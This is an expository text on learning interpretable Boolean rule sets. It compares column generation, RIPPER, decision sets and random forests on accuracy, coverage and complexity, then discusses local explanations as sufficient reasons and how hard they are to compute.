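Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, object to rule sets that leave most cases to a default prediction. Most people classified by such a set get no rule that explains their classification, even if the set is short and accurate. Their method collects candidate rules for every class from boosted trees and discards those that are too long or too inaccurate. It then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases and drops any candidate with too large a share of its cases inside that rule's box.

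If the lender required each rule to be at least 70% accurate and allowed an overlap of up to 40%, the method would start with "income high", which covers seven applicants. It would then drop "debt low", because half of its applicants are already in the "income high" box, and add "debt low AND income low", which gives the third set in the loan table. If the lender allowed an overlap of up to 60%, the method would keep "debt low" and arrive at the first set instead. In both cases it would also add a rule for the defaulters with high debt and low income.

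On twelve datasets, two of them about Alzheimer's disease, the averages on unseen cases were:

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Longest rule | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high-coverage method | 85% | 97% | 4 | 7 |
| faster greedy version | 84% | 91% | 4 | 7 |
| decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues | 82% | 35% | 4 | 8 |
| DefragTrees (merges the regions of a tree ensemble) | 76% | 90% | 10 | 6 |
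| RIPPER | 80% | 31% | 5 | 7 |

The five methods produce similar numbers of rules, but their coverage ranges from about a third to nearly complete. DefragTrees has the fewest rules, so it would be the most interpretable by rule count alone. Its coverage is also high, but its longest rules have ten conditions on average.

A Boolean rule set should not cover every case, however, because its boxes are supposed to contain all the positive cases and no others. A perfect set for the loan data would therefore cover eight of the fourteen applicants, or 57%. RIPPER's coverage may be low for a similar reason, since in two-class problems it learns rules for one class and assigns the remaining cases to the other by default. Antony and colleagues count every uncovered case as unexplained, but a reader of a complete Boolean rule set at least knows that the case failed every rule. They compare methods by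 these measures alone, without asking whether readers find the high-coverage sets easier to use.

Their work on Alzheimer's disease shows that the right measure of interpretability can depend on the use. They aimed to design a shorter screening test from 69 measurements that belong to 11 existing tests. Each additional measurement lengthens the examination, but using the same one in several rules does not. The number of distinct measurements therefore matters, and counting rules or conditions would not capture it. Both of their methods needed at least 18% fewer measurements than DefragTrees.

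Column generation handles some of these measures more easily than others. Length and coverage belong to a single rule, so the master problem can penalize them in that rule's objective coefficient. Overlap needs one extra constraint per positive case, to count the boxes that cover it beyond the first. The number of distinct features is harder, because a condition on income adds nothing to the count if another selected rule already uses income. How much a rule not yet in the master problem would improve the objective then depends on the rest of the set, and each new rule adds its own constraints, as it does under 0-1 loss.

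## How much accuracy a simple rule set costs

A lender who asks how much accuracy a simple rule set loses might mean any of three questions. If the current rule set has twenty rules, how much less accurate would a set of five be? Among methods that produce sets of the same size, which is the most accurate? How much less accurate is the best rule set than an opaque model such as a *random forest*, which takes a vote among a hundred or so decision trees? A method can be more accurate than every other rule learner at every size and still be several percentage points less accurate than a random forest.

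Most of the evidence on column generation comes from experiments on 15 public datasets and the FICO credit data, which Dash and colleagues published in 2018 and Lawless and colleagues extended in 2023. Both papers use ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and averages the results over the ten choices of test part. All the rule and tree learners used the same yes/no columns and the same splits. The researchers limited each column generation run to 300 seconds on a single processor core, partly because they had to run the method many times and partly to show that integer programming works with little computation. The same experiment might turn out better with today's faster solvers.

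### Rule sets of the same size

The first experiment varied each method's complexity setting and plotted accuracy on unseen cases against complexity. It compared column generation with Bayesian Rule Sets and two algorithms by Su and colleagues, *alternating minimisation* and *block coordinate descent*. The latter two start from a fixed number of rules, ten in this experiment, and improve them step by step.

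Column generation had the consistently highest curve on 8 of the 16 datasets (7 of 15 in the 2018 paper). It nearly did on *tic-tac-toe*, and all four methods were about equal on *banknote*. Each competitor led or tied for the lead on only one or two datasets. Column generation did less well on *gas* and *musk*, the two datasets with the most columns. On some datasets it also lost to the algorithms of Su and colleagues at the lowest complexities, so those are worth trying too for a rule set with only two or three conditions. Changing the complexity setting of Bayesian Rule Sets by a factor of a million left most of its rule sets within a narrow range of sizes.

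In a second experiment, column generation and the algorithms of Su and colleagues chose their own complexity settings to maximise accuracy, and Bayesian Rule Sets kept a fixed one. The resulting sets usually differ in size, but a few pairs are close enough to compare directly:

| Dataset | Column generation | Competitor of similar complexity |
|---|---|---|
| heart | 78.9% at 11.3 | alternating minimisation, 72.9% at 11.5 |
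| ionosphere | 90.0% at 12.3 | Bayesian Rule Sets, 86.9% at 12.0 |
| magic | 85.3% at 93.0 | Bayesian Rule Sets, 82.5% at 97.2 |
| transfusion | 77.9% at 5.6 | Bayesian Rule Sets, 76.6% at 6.0 |
| WDBC (breast tumours) | 94.0% at 13.9 | alternating minimisation, 95.8% at 11.6 |

Column generation is ahead by one to six points on the first four datasets. On the tumour data, alternating minimisation is simpler and more accurate.

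Some of this advantage seems to come from generating rules instead of only selecting them. In their Hamming-loss test, Lawless and colleagues selected from random-forest rules without column generation. Accuracy on unseen cases was 83.4% on *magic*, compared with 85.3% for the full method. The full method was also more accurate by 1.1 points on *gas* and by 0.7 on both *adult* and FICO, equally accurate on two other datasets, and less accurate by 0.3 on *musk*. These differences are approximate because the two experiments used different splits and computers.

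### RIPPER, single trees and random forests

The second experiment also included RIPPER, which aims for accuracy above all, CART (a standard decision tree learner) and random forests of 100 trees. In this table, each rule set or tree has its accuracy first and its complexity second:

| Dataset | Column generation | RIPPER | CART | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank-marketing | 90.0% / 9.9 | 89.9% / 56.4 | 89.1% / 3.0 | 88.7% |
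| magic | 85.3% / 93.0 | 84.5% / 177.3 | 82.8% / 125.5 | 86.6% |
| adult | 83.5% / 88.0 | 83.6% / 133.3 | 83.1% / 95.9 | 84.7% |
| FICO | 71.7% / 13.3 | 71.8% / 88.1 | 70.9% / 155.0 | 73.1% |
| heart | 78.9% / 11.3 | 79.3% / 16.0 | 81.6% / 32.0 | 82.5% |
| tic-tac-toe | 100.0% / 32.0 | 98.2% / 32.9 | 90.1% / 67.2 | 98.8% |

The complexity figures for CART come from turning the leaves of one class into rules, and Lawless and colleagues offer them only as a rough guide.

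Column generation and RIPPER are about equally accurate. Column generation scores higher on seven of the 16 datasets, RIPPER on eight, and they tie on one. But column generation usually produces simpler rule sets. Across 14 of the datasets, its rule sets have an average complexity of 24, against 44 for RIPPER, and are simpler on 12. This comparison excludes *gas* and *musk* because the paper prints the same complexity for column generation on both, probably by mistake.

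On *bank-marketing*, column generation matched RIPPER's accuracy with less than a fifth of the complexity, but it wasn't the only method to do so. Alternating minimisation also reached 90.0%, with a complexity of 6.8, and block coordinate descent reached 89.7% with 2.1, which is little more than a single condition. These data need very few rules, and RIPPER doesn't stop adding them early enough.

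FICO is a better case, because column generation was slightly more accurate there than all three competitors from the first experiment. One of its rule sets for these data, which according to Lawless and colleagues won the company's 2018 challenge for interpretable models, predicts good repayment for two groups of customers:

- at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 70, and revolving debt of at most 63% of the credit limit;
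- at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 76, and revolving debt of at most 78% of the limit.

A higher score means lower risk. A customer with a score of 72 and debt at half the limit gets a "yes" with 30 satisfactory accounts and a "no" with 10. The two boxes can't overlap, since one requires more than 22 accounts and the other requires fewer than 23. The complexity is 8, so a loan officer could fit the whole model on a card.

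On *tic-tac-toe*, the rule set is more accurate than the forest. The cases are final board positions, and a player wins with three marks in a row. There are eight possible rows, and the rule for each needs three conditions, so the complexity is $8 + 24 = 32$. Column generation found a rule set of this size with perfect accuracy in all ten test splits. The true answer is a small union of boxes, so a more flexible model has no advantage.

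The random forest is more accurate than column generation on 11 of the 16 datasets. The median difference over all 16 is 0.8 points in the forest's favour, and the largest is 3.6, on *heart* and *ionosphere*.

The forests may be a fairly easy benchmark, however. On *bank-marketing*, the forest and a support vector machine both scored 88.7% with almost no variation between splits, and both probably predicted "no" for nearly everyone. A forest that Antony and colleagues trained on bank data in 2026 reached 90%. On *musk*, the forest scored 86.2%, while a support vector machine scored 97.8%. When the rule sets are compared with the best of the forest, the support vector machine and logistic regression on each dataset, the median gap doubles to about 1.7 points and the largest is 4.9. Choosing the best model after seeing the results slightly overstates the opaque models' accuracy, so the real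 gap is probably between the forest-only figures and these.

### What a smaller budget gives up

On *adult* and *magic*, column generation comes within about a point of the forest's accuracy, but only with a complexity near 90, or more than twenty rules if a typical rule has three conditions. Few people would call such a model simple, so the small gap understates how much accuracy a short rule set would lose.

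Other methods sometimes produced much shorter rule sets than column generation. On *adult*, alternating minimisation reached 83.0% accuracy with a complexity of 15, half a point below column generation with a complexity of 88. On *magic*, it reached 80.7% with a complexity of 11.5, which is 4.6 points below column generation with 93 and 5.9 below the forest. A similar cut in size can therefore lose little accuracy on one dataset and much more on another, and the number of cases or columns doesn't predict how much. These gaps are upper limits on the accuracy lost, since a more accurate set of the same size may exist.

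Three column generation results on *adult* give a rough idea of how accuracy changes with complexity. The rule sets in the table scored 83.5%. Those from the fairness experiments, without an effective fairness limit, scored 82.5% with a complexity of about 50, and those that Röber and colleagues obtained, with a complexity of 24, scored about three points below the table's figure. Accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster as the rule sets get simpler. However, the three runs had different time limits and settings, and alternating minimisation reached 83.0% with a smaller set, so the lowest score probably reflects a poor search more than a true limit on accuracy.

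An empty rule set is sometimes the best choice. On ILPD, a dataset of liver patients, both algorithms of Su and colleagues returned an empty rule set, which gives everyone the same prediction and is right 71.5% of the time. Column generation scored 69.6% with a complexity of 10.9, and RIPPER, CART and the forest also did worse than the empty set. On *transfusion*, a dataset of blood donors, the empty set scores 76.2% and column generation 77.9%. Lawless and colleagues certified that, with a budget of 15, their training loss on this dataset was within 0.7% of the best possible. The rules add only 1.7 points because the features are weak predictors of who will donate, and a better optimiser would hardly help.

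### Choosing the budget costs accuracy too

Accuracy in the second experiment is sometimes lower than on the curves from the first. On *heart*, column generation's curve peaks at 81.3%, but the figure in the table is 78.9%. Dash and colleagues explain the gap differently for small and large datasets.

On small datasets, the problem is choosing the budget $C$. A user doesn't know in advance which budget will work best on new cases, so the researchers split each training set into ten parts again, tried every candidate budget on these inner splits, and kept the one with the highest average accuracy. The heart data leave only about 269 patients for training, and an accuracy near 80% measured on that many patients can be off by more than two points either way by chance. The differences between many budgets are no larger than that, so the choice depends partly on luck. Part of the 2.4-point gap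 could not have been closed, however, because 81.3% is the highest point on a curve, which can be picked only after seeing the test results.

The comparison with CART, which scored 81.6% on these patients, is also uncertain. Both averages have a standard error of 2.4 points, so the 2.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

On large datasets, testing each candidate budget would take more than eight hours, because it requires 100 runs (ten inner splits for each of ten test splits) of 300 seconds each. The researchers cut the limit to 120 seconds per run and 30 seconds per pricing problem, and tried to compensate by pooling the rules found under all budgets. They acknowledge that the shorter limits affected the quality of the solutions.

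A user who trains one model for real use is not under the same time pressure. One reviewer of Dash and colleagues' paper thought even 300 seconds was low, and said a bank that wanted an understandable rule set for fraud detection would happily wait a few days. Another reviewer thought the method would suit only small and medium-sized problems, because very large ones would overwhelm the solver no matter how long it ran.

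### Later comparisons

Column generation has since become a baseline for newer methods, and it does not always outperform them. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) introduced DR-Net, a two-layer neural network that turns into a rule set after training. Each unit in the first layer becomes a rule, and the output unit joins the rules with OR. DR-Net was often more accurate than column generation at comparable complexity, and it matched or beat RIPPER with consistently smaller models. The comparison favoured DR-Net, because it used default values for most of the older methods' settings and measured complexity in the same way as the penalty DR-Net was designed to minimise. The result still suggests that gradient-based training can find good sets of boxes without solving a pricing problem, although it gives no bound on how much better a set could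 be.

The weighted rule sets of Röber and colleagues also scored higher, but they contained far more rules, and the baseline they were compared with seems to have run badly.

Some newer studies leave out column generation. *Efficient Learning of Large Sets of Locally Optimal Classification Rules* (Huynh and colleagues, 2023) presents LORD, a program that collects a very large number of good rules instead of limiting complexity, and classifies each new case by the best rule that covers it. LORD had a higher average accuracy than other leading rule learners, but its rule sets are much larger. Huynh and colleagues object that methods which optimise a whole rule set take a lot of computation and often search only part of the space of rules. This is a fair objection to column generation when it runs with a five-minute limit and random samples of columns, although the method doesn't restrict the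 space in principle.

*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) presents a method that learns rules by exact optimisation. The method matched or beat LORD, RIPPER, CART and a SAT-based method on every public dataset tested, but took longer than the heuristic methods. Its mean accuracy was nearly 99%, more than a percentage point above any competitor. An average that high means the datasets contain little noise. Data like FICO, where even a forest misclassifies more than a quarter of the customers, contain less signal for an exact method to find.

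Antony and colleagues, whose method aims for rules that cover nearly every case, compared their rule sets with random forests on twelve datasets. To two decimal places, the rule sets matched or beat the forest on eight datasets, and trailed it by two points on three others and by three points on *adult*. The sets had at most eleven rules, each with at most four conditions, so on most of the datasets short rules lost almost no accuracy compared with a forest. But the forests used shallow trees, with a depth of at most seven, and on *magic* their forest scored 84%, while the older forest scored 86.6%.

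A method's benchmark score can differ more between papers than the scores of different methods differ within one paper. RIPPER scored 84.5% on *magic* for Lawless and colleagues but 66% for Antony and colleagues, who used other software and allowed it at most ten rules. The decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues scored 72% for Dash and colleagues and 80% for Antony and colleagues. Dash and colleagues couldn't run the decision-set program in reasonable time with more than 1,000 candidate rules, and suspected that it handled their columns badly, whereas Antony and colleagues supplied it with rules from boosted trees. Both low scores are partly due to how the researchers had to run the older method, so a claim that a new learner beats column generation by a point or two deserves some suspicion.

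### Whether there is a trade-off at all

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind Bayesian Rule Sets, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that models need not sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. She says that on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of missed payments, simple classifiers often perform about as well as forests, boosted trees or neural networks once the features are well prepared. Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, where a list of three short rules was about as accurate as a proprietary risk score. She adds that people who can read a model notice and correct errors in the data, so interpretability may raise accuracy. She also grants that interpretable models can take more computation and expert effort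 to build.

Part of the argument rests on the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that predict almost equally well. Vidal and Ferry point out that one can then choose among them for other qualities without giving up performance. The more good models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple, but even a thousand equally good forests do not guarantee that a rule set with a complexity of 10 will predict as well as they do.

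The statistician Leo Breiman, who gave the Rashomon effect its name, took the opposite view. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he held that accuracy and interpretability conflict. Single trees are easy to read but only moderately accurate, while forests predict very well but nobody can follow them. With unlimited data, the best model under a complexity limit can never beat the best model without one, because the limit only removes options. With limited data, the simpler model can do better, because a flexible model may fit noise, as the forest apparently did on ILPD. The main dispute is over how much accuracy simple models lose on ordinary problems.

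The tables mostly support Rudin on this question where the data are noisy. On FICO, *bank-marketing*, *transfusion* and *liver*, a rule set with a complexity below 15 is at most about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than any opaque model tested, and sometimes more accurate. On *compas*, Lawless and colleagues reached 67.6% with a complexity of about 9 and no fairness limit, beating the two methods based on logistic regression, which scored 64.6% and 65.9%.

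The opaque models have a clearer advantage on datasets where high accuracy is possible, though differences in percentage points understate it. On *gas*, column generation is right in 98.0% of cases and the forest in 99.7%, so the rule set makes more than six times as many errors. On the breast-tumour data, the rule set is wrong in 6.0% of cases and the support vector machine in 1.8%. The trade-off between accuracy and readability is real here, and it is hard to say whether a hospital should accept more than three times as many errors for a model its doctors can read.

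A simple model can also be less accurate because its form doesn't suit the data. Logistic regression was the most accurate model on *heart* (83.6%) and on the diabetes dataset *pima* (77.9%), ahead of column generation by 4.7 and 3.8 points. It adds up weighted features and is arguably no more complicated than a rule set, although Dash and colleagues note that many fields may not regard it as interpretable. A weighted sum can produce a slanted boundary directly, while boxes have to approximate one in steps. Logistic regression also used the original measurements instead of yes/no columns cut at deciles, so some of the gap may come from the thresholds.

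All of these datasets have features that a rule can use one at a time. A reviewer of Dash and colleagues' paper asked whether the method could help with a standard task such as recognising handwritten digits. In that task, a condition would test the brightness of a single pixel, so moving the digit slightly to one side could take it out of every box. Rudin's claim about meaningful features doesn't extend to raw pixels, so even a large loss of accuracy on such images would not contradict it.

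## What a rule set says about one prediction

Accuracy and complexity describe a whole rule set, but a rejected loan applicant wants to know why their own application failed. A *global* explanation describes a whole model, and a *local* explanation describes one prediction. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a report on IBM's toolkit of explanation methods, draws this distinction, and *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents the same toolkit, applies it to lending. A loan officer checking an approval can look at similar applicants whom the bank also approved. A customer asking about their own application needs a local method that works from their profile.

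Dash and colleagues give the need to explain individual decisions as one reason for wanting interpretable models. But Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* that column generation doesn't provide what a local explanation requires.

### Coverage, precision and locality

Dandl and colleagues explain a prediction with a box around the case in question. The box marks out how far the features could change without changing the prediction. Let $f$ be the model, $x'$ the case to explain, $B$ the box, and $Y'$ the predictions that count as close enough to the one for $x'$. For a yes/no classifier, $Y'$ contains only the answer that $x'$ received. They judge a box by

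$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{coverage}(B) &= \Pr(x \in B), \\
\text{precision}(B) &= \Pr\big(f(x) \in Y' \mid x \in B\big), \\
\text{locality}(B) &= 1 \text{ if } x' \in B, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Coverage is the share of all cases that lie in the box. Precision is the share of cases in the box that get the same prediction as $x'$. Locality is 1 if the box contains $x'$ and 0 otherwise. The best explanation is the box with the highest coverage among those whose precision and locality are both 1.

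Suppose the lender uses the rule set "debt low OR (debt high AND income high)", which accepts ten of the fourteen applicants. For an accepted applicant with high debt and high income, some possible boxes are:

| Box | Coverage | Precision | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt high AND income high | 4/14 | 1 | 1 |
| income high | 7/14 | 1 | 1 |
| debt high | 8/14 | 4/8 | 1 |
| debt low | 6/14 | 1 | 0 |
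| no conditions | 14/14 | 10/14 | 1 |

"Income high" is the best of these. Its precision is 1 because the rule set accepts all seven applicants with high income, even though only five of them repaid. Precision compares a box with the model's predictions, not with what happened later. Dandl and colleagues estimate it from a dataset, so an estimate of 1 doesn't rule out exceptions that aren't in the data.

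### Does column generation lack locality?

According to Dandl and colleagues, Dash and colleagues' method looks for the best combination of boxes for the whole feature space, and so "does not focus on locality and is not interpretable in our sense". Some of the claims behind this judgment are stronger than others.

A local explanation concerns one given case. "Debt low" is a true statement about whom the lender accepts, but it does not explain why the lender approved someone with high debt.

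The master problem does not single out the applicant who asks for an explanation. Its objective is a total over all the training data, which may not include that applicant. Adding a constraint that some selected rule must cover the applicant would force the model to predict "yes", which changes the decision instead of explaining it.

The solver also chooses boxes that work well together. In the loan data, it selects "debt high AND income high" over "income high" only because of the defaulter whom "debt low" already covers. So an applicant with high debt and high income gets a narrower box because of someone with low debt.

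The last claim is that a local explanation should be a single box. Dandl and colleagues accept only methods that return one, so they exclude techniques that approximate a region with many boxes. This requirement is sensible for explaining one decision, but it is a definition and doesn't show that people can't read a set of boxes. A reader can still pick out the one box that contains the applicant. A single box can even omit a reason for the decision, since an applicant with low debt and high income has two equally good reasons for an approval.

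Together, these claims establish that column generation does not target local explanations. Whether it can still yield them depends on which model needs explaining.

The objection is convincing if the rule set is a surrogate for an opaque model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* mentions this use, in which the column generation learner trains on the predictions of a more complex model. Suppose the fourteen outcomes in the loan data were an opaque model's predictions. The box "debt low" would contain five acceptances and one rejection, so its precision would be 5/6. With a tight budget, an applicant whom the opaque model accepts might not be in any box. Both faults are possible because the learner minimises the total loss, which can leave errors on individual applicants.

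If the rule set itself makes the decisions, every selected box has a precision of 1, because the rule set classifies every point inside it as positive. Every approved applicant is in at least one box, so each approval has a correct local explanation without extra computation, although a larger box might exist. Rejected applicants are in no box, so their explanations have to come from another method.

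### Reasons for an approval

A *sufficient reason* for a prediction is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if dropping any of the facts would break the guarantee. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) builds a theory of explanation on this idea, and *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that other researchers call the same thing a prime implicant explanation or an abductive explanation. Geometrically, a sufficient reason is a box around the case, and dropping a fact enlarges the box. Every possible point in the box gets the same prediction, including points that no dataset contains.

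Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) point out in *Interpretable DNFs* that a satisfied rule is always a sufficient reason, and that some part of it is a minimal one. The minimal reason can be shorter than the rule. An applicant with high debt and high income satisfies "debt high AND income high", which guarantees approval. But "income high" alone also guarantees it, because if the applicant's debt were low, the rule "debt low" would apply instead. The satisfied rule is therefore not minimal, and its unnecessary condition, "debt high", wrongly suggests that high debt helped.

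*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) gives a test for such conditions. A condition is *locally redundant* if the other conditions in its rule already imply it, as "debt at most 1,000" implies "debt at most 2,000". It is *globally redundant* if reversing it gives a rule that covers only cases other rules already accept. Reversing "debt high" gives "debt low AND income high", and "debt low" already accepts all those applicants. Removing the condition leaves "debt low OR income high", which makes the same predictions. Removing "income low" from the other rule set with separate boxes, "income high OR (debt low AND income low)", leaves this same set, so the two sets give opposite impressions because of their redundant conditions.

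Once everything redundant is removed, each rule is a minimal sufficient reason for the cases that satisfy it. But with more conditions, the result can depend on the order of removal, and the remaining rules need not include every minimal reason. In the FICO rule set, for example, the first rule requires at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a score of at least 70 and debt of at most 63% of the limit. The second requires at most 22 accounts, a score of at least 76 and debt of at most 78%.

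None of these conditions is redundant. Consider two customers who satisfy the same rule, each with 30 accounts and debt at half their limit, but one with a score of 72 and the other with a score of 80. The customer with 72 needs all three of the rule's conditions, because with only 10 accounts the answer would be "no". The number of accounts doesn't matter for the customer with 80, because a score of at least 76 and debt of at most 63% guarantee approval above or below the 23-account threshold. These two conditions form a shorter explanation than either rule, and one that appears in neither, so two people who satisfy the same rule can have different best explanations.

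One can also find all the minimal reasons mechanically. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) starts from the classifier in conjunctive normal form, an AND of ORs. For the loan rule set, this is

$$(\text{debt low OR debt high}) \;\text{AND}\; (\text{debt low OR income high}).$$

The first bracket is always true, so we can delete it. The method then crosses out everything that doesn't hold for the applicant. If the applicant has high debt and high income, only "income high" remains, which is the single minimal reason. If the applicant has low debt and high income, "debt low OR income high" remains, so either fact alone is enough. The misleading "debt high" disappears in both cases.

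### Reasons for a rejection

A rejected applicant satisfies no rule, so a sufficient reason for the rejection must include, for each rule, a fact that contradicts one of the rule's conditions. An applicant with high debt and low income fails "debt low" because of the debt and "debt high AND income high" because of the income. The only minimal reason is "debt high AND income low", because neither fact alone rules out an approval.

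One fact can make several rules fail. In the FICO rule set, a score of 65 is too low for both groups, so "score below 70" fully explains the prediction. For a customer with 10 accounts, a score of 72 and debt at half the limit, the explanation needs two facts, because "at most 22 accounts" makes only one rule fail and "score below 76" only the other.

This customer probably also wants to know what to change. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) calls a minimal set of facts about a case a *necessary reason* if breaking it would change the decision or the grounds for it. Here each of the two facts is a necessary reason by itself. Raising the score to 76 would bring approval under the second rule, and reaching 23 accounts would bring approval under the first.

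The advice can be awkward. A customer with 30 accounts, a score of 80 and debt at 70% of the limit is rejected because the first rule allows debt of at most 63% and the second allows at most 22 accounts. Reducing the debt would help, but so would having fewer satisfactory accounts. A lender may not want to tell a customer that the model rejected them because of a longer record of good accounts. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) includes a check for such behaviour among the questions a user should be able to ask about a model. In its example, a higher income should never turn an approval into a rejection.

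A prediction that a small change would reverse may still have no short sufficient reason. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that outputs "yes" when an even number of features are true. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, but the only sufficient reason lists every feature. They also prove that if every prediction of a model has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ facts, then changing at most $k$ features is enough to reverse any prediction, unless the model gives the same answer for every input.

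### Short rule sets have short explanations

A small rule set limits the length of every local explanation. Explaining an approval takes no more facts than the matching rule has conditions, and explaining a rejection takes at most one fact per rule. Each rule uses at least two units of the complexity budget, so with a budget of 10, any rejection can be explained with at most five facts. On *tic-tac-toe*, where the perfect rule set has eight rules with three conditions each, three squares are enough to explain any "yes", while a "no" takes at least three because no two horizontal rows share a square.

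Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a family of models interpretable if some fixed number of facts is enough to explain every prediction of every model in the family. This holds exactly when every model in the family has an equivalent rule set whose total number of conditions stays below some fixed limit. Limiting the size of the whole model therefore also limits how many facts are needed to explain any one prediction, even though the optimisation doesn't account for individual explanations.

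The guarantee is much weaker in the other direction. If every prediction has a reason with at most $k$ facts, the rule set may still need up to $k^k$ rules. Suppose a lender has three groups of three tests, and an applicant must pass at least one test in each group. One passed test from each group explains an approval, and three failed tests in one group explain a rejection. Three facts are therefore enough to explain any decision, but a rule set needs a separate rule for each way of choosing one test per group. That makes 27 rules and a complexity of 108, which is far too long to read.

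A rule set can also give shorter explanations than a decision tree. Cooper and colleagues tested the function "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)", for which two facts explain any answer. Their learner recovered the two rules, while the standard tree learner CART needed a tree of depth 4 to fit the function exactly.

### Why finding a reason can be hard

A proposed rejection reason is valid if its box touches none of the selected boxes, which is easy to check by comparing it with each of them. A proposed approval reason is valid if the selected boxes together fill its entire box. This is harder to check, because filling it may take several boxes, as with "income high" above, and a gap could be anywhere.

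An empty reason, the extreme case, is sufficient only if the rule set classifies everyone as "yes". *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) states that deciding this for a general DNF is *coNP-complete*. One uncovered point is enough to show that the reason fails, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a point, or rules it out, in reasonable time. Checking approval reasons in general is at least as hard, since the empty reason is one of them. In the table of *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011), which compares ways of writing logical formulas, DNF likewise fails the test for whether a set of facts guarantees a "yes", but passes the test required for a rejection.

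Audemard and colleagues prove that even finding one minimal sufficient reason is NP-hard for DNFs. For an approval, their argument amounts to extending an arbitrary rule set with a new yes/no feature, which no existing rule mentions, and a new rule that requires every feature to be true. One then asks for a minimal reason why the extended set accepts a case that satisfies the new rule. If the original set accepts everyone, the only minimal reason is the empty one. If it rejects anyone, the extended set also rejects that person when the new feature is false, so the reason cannot be empty. A fast method for finding minimal reasons would therefore also give a fast way to decide whether a rule set accepts everyone.

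To explain a rejection, one can start with all the facts about the case and drop them one at a time, keeping a fact only if dropping it would allow some rule to be satisfied. This quickly gives a minimal reason, though not always the shortest one. Finding the shortest requires choosing the fewest failed conditions that include at least one from every rule, which is the NP-hard minimum hitting set problem.

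Audemard and colleagues examined nine such tasks, including finding the smallest change that reverses a prediction. All nine are tractable for decision trees but none is tractable for DNFs, so they call DNFs poorly intelligible. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that checking a reason is coNP-complete for random forests too, so a readable rule set is no better than a forest on this worst-case measure. The proof turns the DNF problem into one about forests.

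The worst case matters little for a rule set small enough for a person to read. A set with a complexity of 10 has at most nine conditions, so a computer needs to try at most $2^9 = 512$ combinations of true and false. The thresholds of the FICO rule set divide customers into 18 groups, two by number of accounts, three by score and three by debt. The crossing-out method requires writing the rule set as an AND of ORs, which takes up to one bracket for every way of picking one condition from each rule. That is 9 brackets for the FICO set and 6,561 for *tic-tac-toe*. For 23 rules with three conditions each, about the size of the sets for *magic*, it would be 94 billion, so one would need a method that avoids writing them all out.

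### Rules per case

In *Rule Generation for Classification*, which presents the weighted rule sets, Röber and colleagues object that research on rule learning focuses on global interpretability and neglects individuals. Keeping the total number of rules small is based on the assumption that the same few rules can explain every decision. Rejected loan applicants may expect a specific explanation of how to change their status, and patients may need individual advice. Röber and colleagues argue that, for this purpose, the total number of rules matters less than the number that apply to one person.

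A short rule set can offer more than the objection implies, although the objection is correct about what the optimiser minimises. The two FICO rules are the same for everyone, but the customers above were rejected for different reasons and could change different things. Weighted rule sets do have one advantage for rejections. Because they contain rules for both classes, a rejected applicant can often see a rule that counted against them without working out how every approval rule failed.

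Röber and colleagues measure local interpretability by the average number of rules that contribute to a prediction. The best score isn't obvious. A decision tree always scores 1, but they consider several rules per case an advantage, as long as there aren't too many, because the combination is more personal. Over their 18 two-class datasets, the weighted sets average 4.1 rules per case and the Boolean sets 1.2. The rules that apply to a case have about 3.0 conditions each in the weighted sets and 3.9 in the Boolean ones, so a reader must read roughly twelve conditions per case for a weighted set and five for a Boolean one. If less reading is better, the Boolean sets do better on this local measure, even though the method that builds them ignores individual cases.

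Their main example uses 395,492 loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, with 42 features and about 10% of the loans in the positive class. They first trained small models and then models tuned for accuracy:

| Model | Rules | Rules per loan | Accuracy | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weighted rules, small | 7 | 1.25 | 97.6% | 87.5% |
| weighted rules, tuned | 44 | 6.55 | 99.0% | 94.7% |
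| Boolean rule set, small | 1 | 1.00 | 92.2% | 39.5% |
| Boolean rule set, tuned | 4 | 1.35 | 93.9% | 59.1% |

In an earlier version of the paper, the small weighted model had six rules and used an average of 1.05 per loan, with almost the same accuracy. If every loan satisfies at least one rule, then at most 5% satisfy more than one, and a reader could ignore the weights for nearly every loan. This is a good result for a model with an accuracy above 97% and a much higher F1-score than the Boolean sets. The tuned model is 1.4 points more accurate but uses about five times as many rules per loan.

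The small Boolean set has an average of 1.00, but its accuracy and F1-score imply that its one rule covers only about 3% of the loans. The average must therefore either leave out the other 97% or count the default prediction as a rule. Either way, it does not measure how hard it is to explain a prediction to someone who satisfies no rule.

One satisfied rule is always a sufficient reason in a Boolean rule set, but not necessarily in a weighted model, even when a case satisfies few rules. Suppose "income high" votes for approval with a weight of 1 and "debt high" votes for rejection with a weight of 2. An applicant with high income and low debt satisfies only the first rule and gets the loan. But "income high" is not a sufficient reason, because the same applicant would be rejected with high debt. The approval depends on the low debt, which is not a condition in any rule the applicant satisfies.

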